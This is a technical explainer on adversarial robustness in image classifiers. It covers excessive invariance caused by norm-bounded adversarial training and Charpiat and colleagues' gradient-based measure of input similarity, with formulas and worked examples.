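Robust accuracy has the same flaw, because it counts "cat" as correct for every input within the budget, and ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give that answer. The budget causes this flaw, so using a different divergence wouldn't fix it.

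A smaller budget helps, but may not remove the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, the networks trained at larger budgets matched people's labels for the altered digits less often. Even networks trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, and one trained at 0.2 did worse on changes of 0.3 or more. The excessive invariance extended to changes larger than the training budget, although robustness to ordinary attacks mostly doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust training makes classifiers more vulnerable to changes of this kind. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the effect, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

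The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is far smaller than those used on MNIST. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so the problem is probably much milder on CIFAR-10. But that distance is measured only between images in the dataset, and a perturbation could produce an image of another class that is not in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and they suspect that defences trained at 32/255 are already too invariant.

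Robust training seems to have the opposite effect when the size of the change is unlimited. It makes metamers more recognisable, and Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that robust networks rarely give nearly the same logits to images of different classes. These results are compatible. Adversarial training makes the output vary less close to each training image, where a few changes may be meaningful, and can still make it harder to find a picture that looks nothing like a cat but produces the same logits as a picture of one.

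### Comparing gradients instead of outputs

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, object to comparing inputs by their outputs because "a same output might be obtained for different reasons". They propose treating two inputs as similar if adjusting the network's weights to change the output for one also changes the output for the other.

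Take a network with a single output $f_\theta(x)$. The smallest adjustment to the weights θ that raises the output for x by a small amount η is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2}$$

For another input x′, the output then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|^2}$$

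The numerator is the gradient inner product, which measures the influence of each input on the other. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives a symmetric similarity between −1 and 1:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\|}$$

Charpiat and colleagues prove that inputs with a similarity of 1 have equal outputs. This follows when the last layer is a weighted sum of activations, because the derivative of the output with respect to each of its weights is the activation that weight multiplies. Equal gradients therefore require equal activations, which give equal outputs. But inputs with equal outputs can have a similarity below 1, so the measure can separate inputs that a divergence can't.

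Suppose the classifier that relies on $x_2$ also receives a third feature, $x_3$, for background brightness, and its output is a weighted sum with weights (0, 1, 0). The gradient with respect to the weights is then the input itself. For the input (0.5, 1, 0.5), the output is 1. Changing $x_1$ to −0.5 changes the true class but leaves the output at 1, while the cosine similarity between the two gradients is only 0.67. The gradient depends on $x_1$ even though its weight is 0, because a training step could change that weight.

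Changing the background to −0.5 instead also leaves the output at 1 and gives a similarity of 0.67. The measure shows that two inputs differ, but not whether the difference is harmless or changes the class.

With several classes, each pair of inputs has a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the different outputs. Charpiat and colleagues normalize this matrix and average its diagonal to get one number. They recommend using the negative log-probabilities as outputs and treat them as equivalent to the logits, the values before the softmax, but the two behave differently here. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the gradients of the log-probabilities are linearly dependent, and the normalization would have to invert a matrix that has no inverse. The logits generally avoid this problem. Dividing all the logits by a fixed temperature changes the divergences but not the similarity,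 because it scales every gradient equally.

The similarity can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. In a network whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But it changes the gradients, and therefore the similarity. Charpiat and colleagues mention that using natural gradients would remove this dependence on the weights chosen.

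Comparing gradients also takes far more memory and computation than comparing outputs. For a network with 10 million weights and ten classes, the gradients for one image contain 100 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes at ordinary precision, while its output contains ten. When only a rough count of the images in a dataset that resemble a given one is needed, Charpiat and colleagues reduce the work by adding up all the normalized gradients once and comparing each image with the total. This takes two passes through the data instead of a comparison of every pair. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) looks for a smaller representation that needs no gradients.

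Little of the evidence so far concerns attacks. On satellite images, the nearest neighbours by gradient similarity usually showed the same kind of buildings and vegetation, though some looked unrelated. Rewarding similarity within each class during training sped up early learning on MNIST but made little or no difference on CIFAR-10, and the researchers left adversarial robustness to future work. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) had earlier used the size and angle of gradients to separate attacked inputs from normal ones, but these were gradients of the loss, so the comparison also depends on the label assigned to each input.

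A better measure of similarity is unlikely to provide a shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always places two images of the same class closer than two images of different classes. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Constructing the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.
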